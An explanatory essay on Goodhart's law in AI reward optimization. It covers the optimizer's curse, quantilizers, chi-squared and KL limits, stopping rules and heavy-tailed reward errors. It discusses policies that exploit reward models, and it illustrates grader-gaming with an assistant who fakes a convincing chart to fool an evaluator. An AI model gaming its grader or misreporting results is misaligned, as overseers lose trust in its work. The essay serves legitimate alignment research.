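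The smartest person is still rich, at nearly 3 standard deviations above average wealth. Best-of-n selection also gives a good result. With 1,000 draws and equal variances in true value and error, the top scorer is the best draw only about one time in eight. But its true value averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which would rank about eleventh in the thousand, and it has only about a 0.1% chance of being worse than an average draw. A designer who needs a very good answer loses little by taking the top scorer, and has no better way to choose without more information.

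### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts see the same effect when the option they choose disappoints them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative will on average be worth less than estimated, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be the highest. For the same reason, the lowest bidder for a building contract has probably underestimated the costs.

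Suppose there are three alternatives, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 alternatives the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Choosing the highest estimate still loses no value, because all the alternatives are equally good.

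When the alternatives differ more, the disappointment shrinks and the choice improves. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best of the three 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced disappointment figures that were too small because of a simulation error.

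In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision-maker who faces one of several situations, picks the option that looks better in each, and values the whole plan by averaging the estimates. This valuation is too optimistic, but Gelman stresses that the curse does not lie in making bad decisions. *Goodhart Taxonomy* counts both the optimizer's curse and the tendency of correlated variables to diverge at their extremes as regressional Goodhart, in which the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

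This advice works only if the errors are about equally large for every option. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. Nine of the estimates are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. The tenth estimate is 50 and has no error. The nine uncertain boxes all hold 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest estimate yields five fewer coins than choosing the tenth box.

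Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst believed about the values beforehand, and to rank the options by the result. The difference between two 20-sided dice has a variance of 66.5. If the analyst expects boxes to hold 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, then k is 25/91.5, or 0.27. The estimate of 60 shrinks to about 49, so the certain 50 ranks higher. When all options have equally noisy estimates and the same prior, this correction lowers the forecasts but does not change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier, a search on raw scores favours the options with those estimates. A reward model is probably less accurate on unusual answers, so a hard search may favour such answers for this reason alone.

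### A proxy with no expected overestimate

A designer could in principle build the correction into the proxy by scoring each option at its posterior mean, which is its expected true value given all the available evidence. This proxy would have no expected overestimate, however hard a search optimizes it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a one-line proof in an appendix to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, as a step towards a scaling law for reward models.

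Let T be the evidence, here a set of comparisons between answers, and let A be the set of answers on offer for a prompt. A selection rule sees T and A and picks answer i with probability π(i | T, A). The proxy score is Uᵢ = E[Vᵢ | T]. Then

E[V of the pick] = E[ Σ π(i | T, A) · E[Vᵢ | T, A] ] = E[ Σ π(i | T, A) · Uᵢ ] = E[U of the pick].

1. The first equality holds because the rule knows nothing about true values beyond T and A. Given those, the pick is worth the average of E[Vᵢ | T, A], weighted by the chance of picking each answer.
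2. The second equality uses the condition that A is independent of the true values and the evidence. Learning which answers are on offer then changes no estimate, so E[Vᵢ | T, A] equals E[Vᵢ | T], which is the proxy score.
3. The resulting sum is the expected proxy score of the pick.

The proof does not depend on how π chooses an answer. It covers best-of-n, a complete search, and even a saboteur who knows only T and A and does the most damage by picking the answer with the lowest score. Expected score equals expected true value under every rule, so the rule that maximizes the score also maximizes the expected true value.

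In the example with equal variances, the posterior mean is U/2. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-1,000 still picks the same option. But that option's mean score is now 2.3, the same as its mean true value.

The guarantee holds even when the error depends on V, as it does for the halved proxy, which tends to underrate the best options and overrate the worst. It depends on the kind of unbiasedness, which Smith and Winkler describe as a matter of proper conditioning. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average among options with the same true value, while a posterior mean is right on average among options with the same score. A search selects by score, so only the posterior mean stays right on average after selection.

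In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the true values of different answers are independent, so an answer that appears in no comparison has a posterior mean equal to the prior mean. A strange answer that was never compared therefore gets an average score, and the search won't select it over an answer with good evidence behind it.

The condition on A fails when someone chooses what to offer based on the true values. Suppose half of the used cars of a certain model are worth $8,000 and half $2,000, so the posterior mean is $5,000. If owners keep the good cars and sell the bad ones, every buyer who pays $5,000 loses $3,000, because the estimate was correct for all cars of that model but not for the ones on offer. A hostile person who writes answers to fool a reward model breaks the condition in the same way. The condition can also fail without hostility if the language model that writes the candidates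 has information about their quality that the reward model lacks, although the true value may then be higher or lower than the score.

### Fitted proxies

The most practical objection is that developers do not compute posterior means. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the more one answer outscores another, the more likely people are to choose it.

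The difference matters most where there is little evidence. Suppose each answer had its own score, and one answer had won its only comparison. Raising its score always makes that win more likely, so the best-fitting score is infinite. An answer that had won 99 of 100 comparisons against average rivals would get a high but finite score, so the search would pick the answer with one win. A posterior mean would rank the answer with 99 wins higher. If true values are normally distributed and the comparison was accurate, one win against a random rival raises an answer's expected true value by only about 0.56 standard deviations.

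Real reward models share their weights across all answers, and training stops before scores can grow without bound. But an ordinary fit does not pull the score of an unfamiliar answer towards the average, as a posterior mean would. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward, which lowers uncertain scores, succeeds. The pessimistic method still needs data that cover the relevant answers.

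The theorem still holds under this objection, but its guarantee does not cover the proxies in use. How much is lost depends on how far the fitted scores are from posterior means among the answers the search reaches, and accuracy on typical answers is weak evidence of that distance.

### Errors that depend on the true value

If the error X is independent of the true value V, then raising an option's V raises its score and so its chance of winning, whatever the distribution of X. The winner of best-of-n is therefore at least as good, on average, as a random draw, though stronger optimization can still undo earlier gains.

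In two examples from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error is independent of them. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the expected true value climbs to about 0.9 as the selection threshold rises, and stays there. If the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are much more common, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average before any selection, because a huge score comes almost entirely from error and carries no information about the true value. By contrast, guarantees similar to those for normal error hold for some other light-tailed errors.

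Selection can do worse than no selection at all only if the error depends on V, as it does for the exploit that scores 10 and is worth −10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected true value can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value. In their construction, only the tail of the error differs, with worse options having a slightly higher chance of enormous errors, so checking each level for bias or noise would not reveal the problem.

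Majka and El-Mhamdi's example has a goal that is never negative and averages 1, with larger errors where the goal is small. In one version, the options that score above 20 have an expected goal of about 0.0025. They find that, at very high thresholds, the expected goal is smaller when the tail of the error is lighter. That result depends on measuring optimization pressure by the threshold, which fewer options pass when the tail is lighter. If pressure is the share of options kept, the difference disappears as that share shrinks towards zero, because the expected goal becomes nearly equal to the share however heavy the tail is. The harm in this example comes from the errors being larger where the goal is small.

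El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate how such a link could arise. A recommendation algorithm suggests content, and the user asks for more or less of some quality. The user's answers drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown, but the designers' proxy underestimates this drift by a factor of ten in one parameter. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and true satisfaction is 0.8. If the errors were normally distributed, the version with the highest proxy score would achieve about 80% of the available gain. In the simulation, its true value is only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that the top scorer can do poorly even when the proxy correlates strongly with true satisfaction.

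*On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) traces some failures to causal structure. One of its three cases is confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the goal and what the model learns from. More data of the same kind would not remove the resulting error.

None of these examples refutes the posterior-mean argument. A designer who knew how errors depended on V would give the suspicious high scorers a low posterior mean, so the search would avoid them. In the recommendation example, the designers treated a guess about the user as a fact. If they had averaged over a range of plausible users, a version tuned to the wrong guess would have scored lower.

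### What the prior has to get right

The argument therefore depends on what the designer believes about options that score unusually well. In the worked example, one output in 1,000 is an exploit with U = 10 and V = −10. A designer who knows this corrects a score of 10 to −10, and best-of-10,000 on the corrected scores yields a mean V of about 2.7. A designer who believes all errors are normally distributed corrects the 10 to 5 instead, so the search picks the exploit and V is −10.

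The second designer could do much better by allowing for a small chance that an output exploits the proxy. An ordinary output has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring 10 or more. Suppose the designer thought that one output in a million might exploit the proxy, and that a tenth of those would score at least 10. The designer should then put the odds that an output with such a score is an exploit at more than 100,000 to 1. If whether an output exploits the proxy is unrelated to its true value, the corrected score is close to 0 and the search does not select the exploit.

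Doubt helps less when exploits score within the range of good outputs. About one ordinary output in 90,000 scores 6 or more. Under the same prior, an output that scores 6 is about a hundred times more likely to be ordinary than an exploit, so the designer trusts it. But if one output in 1,000 is in fact an exploit that scores 6, an output with that score is about 90 times more likely to be an exploit than ordinary. A test of 500 outputs would probably include no exploits, so the designer would keep the mistaken prior.

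The boxes of coins show the same sensitivity without any exploits. If the analyst believes that the contents vary with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the estimate of 60 shrinks only to 54, and the analyst gives up a certain 50 for a box that holds 45. More data would correct this mistake for common options, but for the rare options that a stronger search reaches, the posterior mean stays close to what the designer assumed.

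## The case for optimizing only up to a limit

If exploits are rare and only a strong search finds them reliably, a weaker search can gain much of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. In the worked example, where one output in 1,000 scores 10 but has a true value of −10, best-of-n raised mean true value until about 25 to 30 draws. At 30 draws, it returned an exploit only 3% of the time. People who favour limits can accept that a full search may do as much damage as an adversary, and that ordinary noise only shrinks the gain. For them, the practical question is how far to optimize before the damage outweighs the gain.

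### Drawing at random from the top

The best-known limited optimizer is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks the options by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, so a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the best-scoring 1%.

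A q-quantilizer samples from ordinary actions, restricted to the top fraction q by proxy score. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 1/q times its original level. If ordinary actions cause $10 of unforeseen damage on average, a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average, however badly the proxy tracks the damage.

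Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this ceiling. The ceiling must hold for every possible kind of harm, including harm that comes from a single option, so no option may become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that rule because it gives the top-scoring options the most probability the rule allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

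Best-of-100 has the same ceiling but uses it less efficiently. The table compares the two. Its last two rows use the worked example, and the others assume normally distributed scores.

| | 0.01-quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in an option's probability | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Share of results from the top 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Mean score, in standard deviations above average | 2.67 | 2.51 |
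| KL divergence from the base, in nats | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance of returning an exploit | 10% | 9.5% |
| Mean true value with exploits present | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A quantilizer's safety depends on q, and when q is too small it can do worse than best-of-n. In the worked example, its mean true value peaks at about 1.2 when q is 4%, slightly above the best that best-of-n achieves. But when q is 0.1%, the top fraction consists entirely of exploits, so the mean true value is −10, compared with −5.5 for best-of-1,000. The guarantee still holds, since exploits have become exactly 1,000 times as likely, the most it allows, but it gives no protection at this q.

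An older idea, satisficing, is to accept any option whose score passes a threshold. MIRI notes that a satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximizes the score, since this is a very effective way to pass the threshold. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do it, because the base distribution would give it very little probability.

### A limit on the average error

The 1/q ceiling limits how much more likely any single option can become. A designer can instead limit the average increase by capping the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average of (w − 1)² over the base distribution, where w is an option's probability after optimization divided by its base probability.

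Let m be the mean error before optimization. Since w averages 1 over the base distribution, optimization changes the mean error by

E[(w − 1)(X − m)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The mean error therefore rises by at most

√(χ² × Var(X)).

This holds for any error with finite variance, whether or not the error depends on the true value. The error reaches the limit only if w increases linearly with X, which is the w an adversary would choose under a fixed cap on χ².

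For best-of-n, when ties are negligible, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so best-of-100 can raise the mean error by at most about 7 standard deviations. This limit grows with the square root of n, as does the error term Huang and colleagues derived for best-of-n.

KL divergence gives less protection because it averages the logarithm of w. Suppose optimization makes a one-in-a-billion option a million times as likely, so it turns up once in 1,000 results. This adds about 1,000 to the χ² divergence but only 0.014 nats to the KL divergence. A KL limit can therefore allow a rare option with a huge error to become far more likely, so it can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

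Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the χ² limit into a guarantee about true value. They measure proxy and true reward in standard deviations and assume a correlation of r between them under a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before optimization. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz limit to the remainder gives

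true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the optimized policy must be better than the base policy. A designer who knows r can check this without observing the true reward after optimization.

The guarantee is weak at moderate correlations. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.71, best-of-10 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.1 standard deviations of true value, compared with 1.1 if the true goal were normal too. At best-of-100, the formula allows a loss of up to 3.5 standard deviations, although the gain in the normal case would be 1.8. Guaranteeing any gain from best-of-100 would require a correlation above about 0.93.

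### Limits in simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on five tasks in which optimizing the proxy without a limit led to worse behaviour than the base policy. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

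| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a limit | Proxy with a χ² limit | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the limit, every policy did better than its base policy. In traffic control and insulin dosing, the limited policy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the limited policy achieved only 11% of that improvement.

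Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of limit and reported the strength that gave the best true reward, a comparison that a designer could not normally make. The experiments therefore show that a useful limit existed in each task, but not that someone who could see only the proxy would have found it. The χ² limits worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, which makes the exact choice less important. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that strong optimization could exploit it too.

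The choice between χ² and KL mattered less than what the limit applied to. Except for the chatbot's, the χ² limits in the table restrict how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A common alternative restricts only how much the policy's choice of action differs from the base policy's in the same situation. In insulin dosing, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time, which counts as a small change in action, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Limits on actions alone failed to improve on the base policy in this task. KL limits on situations and actions together did nearly as well as χ² limits.

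The two ways of applying the limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that take many steps, where small departures can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues note that Huang and coauthors had also proposed replacing KL with χ² for models trained on human preferences, in a mainly theoretical 2024 paper.

### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward can fall. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward increases fastest.

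Optimizing a proxy is like walking across a fenced field. Suppose the proxy points due north and the true goal points 30° west of north. Walking north at first makes progress on both. Then the walker meets a fence and can only follow it, heading 70° east of north. This path still leads slightly north, so the proxy keeps rising, but it is 100° away from the direction of the true goal, so every step lowers the true reward.

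Suppose the designer knows the direction of the proxy, but knows only that the direction of the true goal is within an angle θ of it. If the path turns away from the proxy by an angle φ, the true goal could lie on the opposite side, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. Progress toward the true goal is certain only while φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently while cos φ exceeds sin θ. The proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate, is cos φ, so the rule is to stop when that fraction falls below sin θ.

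If θ is 30°, optimization should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. The threshold is 17% of the fastest rate if θ is 10° and 87% if θ is 60°, so a larger θ means stopping earlier. In the field example, the proxy rises along the fence at cos 70°, or 34%, of its fastest rate, so a designer who allowed for a 30° difference would stop at the fence.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but the runs lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

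The rule gives up so much improvement because it stops as soon as performance on any possible true goal within the angle θ would start to fall, even if performance on most of the others would still be rising. In that respect, the rule treats the true goal as though an adversary had chosen it, which is reasonable if a decline would be catastrophic but wasteful if it would only be disappointing. Karwowski and colleagues also warn that if the true goal lies outside the assumed angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

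### Why a little pressure can help

Marklund and colleagues argued that a safe proxy might need a prohibitive amount of information, but they also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. It concerns the policies that do best on average when nobody knows anything about the environment or the designer's goal. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, then some proxy, optimized with some level of pressure, gives a better expected result than those policies do. This holds however few bits of information the proxy may contain.

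The optimizer has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the optimization pressure λ in place of 1/β. When λ is very small, optimization raises the expected true value by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value. A positively correlated proxy therefore helps at first, even if it fails badly later.

Goldilocks' law supports the view that some optimization can be useful, but it is only an existence claim. A tiny improvement at a tiny λ would satisfy it. It doesn't specify how to find the proxy, how large the gain will be, or at what pressure the gain becomes a loss, so it doesn't help a designer choose when to stop.

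### Not building systems that seek high grades

Some alignment researchers think that limiting optimization doesn't fix the main mistake, which is building systems that aim to find plans a grader (any procedure for evaluating plans) scores highly. They propose not building such systems. For such a system, a plan that fools the grader is as good as one that deserves its score. As the system gets better at searching, it also gets better at finding the grader's errors.

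Suppose a laboratory has two assistants. One wants the experiments to be right, and the other wants whatever the head of the laboratory would rate as good work. They behave much the same until they learn that the head rarely checks the raw data. A convincing chart of bad data is then useful only to the assistant who wants a good rating. Replacing the head with a more careful judge would help only until that assistant found another weakness.

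The proposal concerns a trained system's goal, so developers could still use a grader during training. They would aim for a system whose goal is the result itself and which uses evaluations to plan, instead of one whose goal is a good evaluation. This removes the reason to look for exploits, but it moves the difficulty to training, where developers would need a way to produce the intended goal and check that they had succeeded.

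The proposal also doesn't escape the optimizer's curse completely. An assistant who sincerely wants correct results still has to estimate which experiment will work best, and a search over billions of possible experiments would favour the most overestimated ones. Supporters can fairly reply that sensible planning considers only a few good candidates, but this relies on limiting the search. The claim that every grader will fail is also stronger than the mathematics supports. When errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, seeking higher scores keeps producing better options, so the claim holds only if graders have errors that can be exploited to outscore honest work.

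### Setting the limit without knowing the errors

Each limit requires a number that the designer may not have. A quantilizer needs the base rate of harm, a χ² limit needs the variance of the error or its correlation with the goal, and the stopping rule needs θ. If the number is wrong, the limit can give the designer false confidence.

Suppose a designer wants a 0.01-quantilizer to return an exploit no more than 1% of the time. The ceiling guarantees this if exploits make up at most one in 10,000 base outputs. To be 95% confident of that from random testing, the designer would have to check about 30,000 outputs and find no exploits. With q at 0.001, the number rises to about 300,000. Someone would also have to judge the true value of each output, which is the work the proxy was supposed to replace.

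The variance of a proxy's error is hard to measure when a few errors are enormous. In the worked example, the proxy overrates exploits by 20 points, and the variance is about 1.4. If it overrated them by 200 points, the variance would be about 41. A test of 500 outputs would probably include no exploits, and would then give an estimate of about 1 in both cases.

Limiting optimization is still useful when testing is imperfect. Whatever the error rate, best-of-n sampling makes any outcome at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, while a full search has no such limit.

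### What the base distribution contributes

A limit keeps behaviour close to the base distribution, so the limit is safe only if the base distribution is safe. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizing depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

Taylor also identifies a problem when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose a typical action does $1,000 of good and $999 of harm on average, through consequences that the proxy does not track. The base distribution looks safe only because the good and harm nearly cancel. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the harm to nearly $100,000 without increasing the good.

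Repeated decisions cause another problem, because the ceilings multiply if a system quantilizes each decision separately. Ten decisions, each drawn from the top half of the options, can make a particular sequence up to 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution, even though each decision looks only mildly selective. Quantilizing whole sequences would keep the factor at 2, but the system would have to evaluate complete plans before acting.

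Quantilizing by sampling is simple when q is moderate. A designer can draw 1,000 answers and choose at random from the ten that score highest. This becomes impractical when q is very small, and it doesn't produce a model that quantilizes on its own. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Giving up unusual solutions

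Developers often want optimization to find things that nobody would have thought of. A limit based only on rarity makes this difficult because it restricts an unusual cure as much as an equally unusual disaster.

Suppose the base distribution contains an excellent research plan that turns up once in a billion draws. A quantilizer that returned it half the time would need a q of about two in a billion, which would allow expected harm to rise 500 million-fold. At q = 0.01, expected harm could rise only 100-fold, but the excellent plan would appear at most once in ten million attempts.

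Marklund and colleagues concede that constraining capabilities also limits the value a system can produce. They suggest updating the proxy while the system works, so that the designer can comment on its behavior and answer its queries about outcomes it is uncertain about. A better base model would also help by making good plans more common before selection. Unlike a limit on optimization pressure, both approaches add information about which unusual options are good.

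A limit is also hard to maintain under competition because it lowers the proxy score. In the worked example, a developer who stops at best-of-30 gets a mean score of 3.1 and a mean true value of 1.1, while a rival who uses best-of-1,000 gets 8.0 and −5.5. If customers and investors can see only the proxy score, the careful developer looks much worse. A developer has a commercial reason to stop near the peak in true value if buyers notice that value quickly. But when harm appears late or falls on someone else, keeping to the limit would probably take an agreement or regulation that binds competitors as well.

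## How heavy the tail of the proxy's error is

An option can get a very high proxy score because its true value is high or because the proxy overrates it enormously. Which is more common among the top scorers depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, so much of the dispute about strong optimization depends on how heavy the tail of the error is.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and the proxy scores each answer V + X, where the error X is independent of V. An answer that scores 5 is either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5, so the odds that it is right depend on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5. The table compares three kinds of error: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential tail in which each extra point makes an error e times rarer, and a power law in which the chance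 of an error above x is 1/x³.

| Proxy score | Chance of being right, normal error | Exponential tail | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, each extra point of error is harder to get than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of a right answer.

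Formally, a quantity is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, its chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(ax), grows without limit as x increases. The power-law error meets this definition. The other two errors are light-tailed, although the exponential one is on the border.

### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL limit protects a language model from a heavy-tailed proxy. Their first theorem starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a mean one asks for, and however small a KL divergence, some other distribution achieves both. The proof constructs one:

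1. Choose a gain c and a threshold t larger than c.
2. Make every outcome above t more likely by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t. Make all other outcomes slightly less likely.
3. The outcomes above t average more than t, so they add at least about c to the mean.
4. If F(t) is the original chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) grows in proportion to t, and the divergence levels off. With a normal tail, log(1/F(t)) grows like t²/2, so the divergence keeps rising. The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, for c = 10.

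| Threshold t | Probability above t | Power law | Exponential tail | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

At a threshold of 1,000, the power-law construction raises the frequency of certain outcomes from once in a billion draws to once in a hundred. Best-of-n would need about ten million draws to do the same, and its KL divergence would be about 15 nats, compared with 0.15 for the construction. The change would exceed the χ² limits discussed earlier.

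*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergences of order above 1 bound the expected reward for a family of heavy tails. It also shows that the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavy ones. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws multiplies this bound by 4 at θ = 1/2, compared with 1.4 for a normal-like tail. The family does not include power laws, which have even heavier tails.

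Kwa and colleagues' third theorem extends the construction to language models. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, and the average KL divergence per token is no greater than the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of texts. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward level, some policy has a higher average reward and a near-zero KL divergence from the base model.

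If true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model can't have a much higher average V. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the proxy reward rises without limit but the model is no more useful than before training.

The theorems prove that such policies exist but don't show that training will find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the usual KL-penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, which could allow V to grow too. They are more pessimistic about systems that hold KL to a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme the exploits are. If it exploits the proxy 1% of the time for a reward of 10,000, those exploits contribute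 100 points to the average. The policy can then gain more reward than it loses by giving up a few points of ordinary quality to allow more extreme exploits.

Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in training. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on a proxy reward, which combined a reward model's score, treated as the true goal, with a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. They used an adjustable penalty to try to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual, then text crowded with them, as the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a policy, but not that real reward models have such errors, since they added this one deliberately. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

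### What a KL budget allows when the tail is light

Their second theorem shows the opposite for light tails. In that case, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the mean can rise, and the maximum rise shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. For normally distributed error, a short derivation that Aouad and colleagues use for true reward gives the exact rate.

The derivation starts from an inequality that holds for any quantity f:

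average of f after optimization ≤ KL + log(average of e^f before optimization).

Let f = a(X − m), where m is the mean error before optimization and a is any positive number. If X is normal with standard deviation σ, the last term equals a²σ²/2. With a KL budget of K, dividing by a gives

rise in mean error ≤ K/a + aσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when a = √(2K)/σ, which gives

rise in mean error ≤ σ√(2K).

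No tighter limit is possible, because shifting a normal distribution upwards by σ√(2K) takes exactly K nats. At 10 nats, the mean error can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations. With an exponential error, it can rise by up to 12.6 standard deviations, and the limit is roughly proportional to K when K is large. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(aX) is infinite for every positive a, so the inequality gives no limit.

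This limit holds even if the error depends on true value. If the scores are also normal, the best policy within the budget raises the mean score by √(2K) times the score's standard deviation. Mean true value must therefore rise by at least √(2K) times the score's standard deviation minus the error's standard deviation, with the subtraction done first. When V and X are independent and each has a variance of 1, the guaranteed gain at 10 nats is 1.9, and the actual gain is 3.2. The guarantee disappears if the error varies as much as the score does.

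### Where the true value ends up

The exact solution for a KL penalty contains the factor exp(U/β), which splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent and these factors have finite averages, the true value V ends up distributed exactly as if the designer had optimized it directly with the same β. The error accounts for some of the KL divergence but doesn't lower V. Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem states that, when the error has light tails and V has no upper bound, the average of V grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

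Their last two theorems concern a search that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, again with V and X independent. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the average V of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average approaches V's average over all options. The second result requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always due to just one of them.

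Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when true values have an upper limit, best-of-n approaches that limit if the proxy's error is normal, but levels off below it if the error has an exponential tail, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example.

Simulations by Kwa and colleagues match the theory. They ran best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, using errors that usually varied half as much as the true value. Mean V rose throughout when the error was normal, but with most of the heavy-tailed errors it began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws. With Lévy-distributed errors, which have infinite variance, it never rose much above the base average.

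In catastrophic Goodhart, independent heavy-tailed error makes the search useless but doesn't favour low values, so it is not worst-case selection. In the example of right and wrong answers, a power-law error eventually leaves about half of the selected answers right, the same as with no selection. A saboteur choosing from the same large sample could return a wrong answer nearly every time.

Even light-tailed errors can change where selection ends up if they depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. Errors have variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and the proxy is exact otherwise. As selection gets stronger, the V of the top scorers approaches 1, because within that band a higher V still makes a high score more likely. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0, but their point still holds, since V does not grow without limit.

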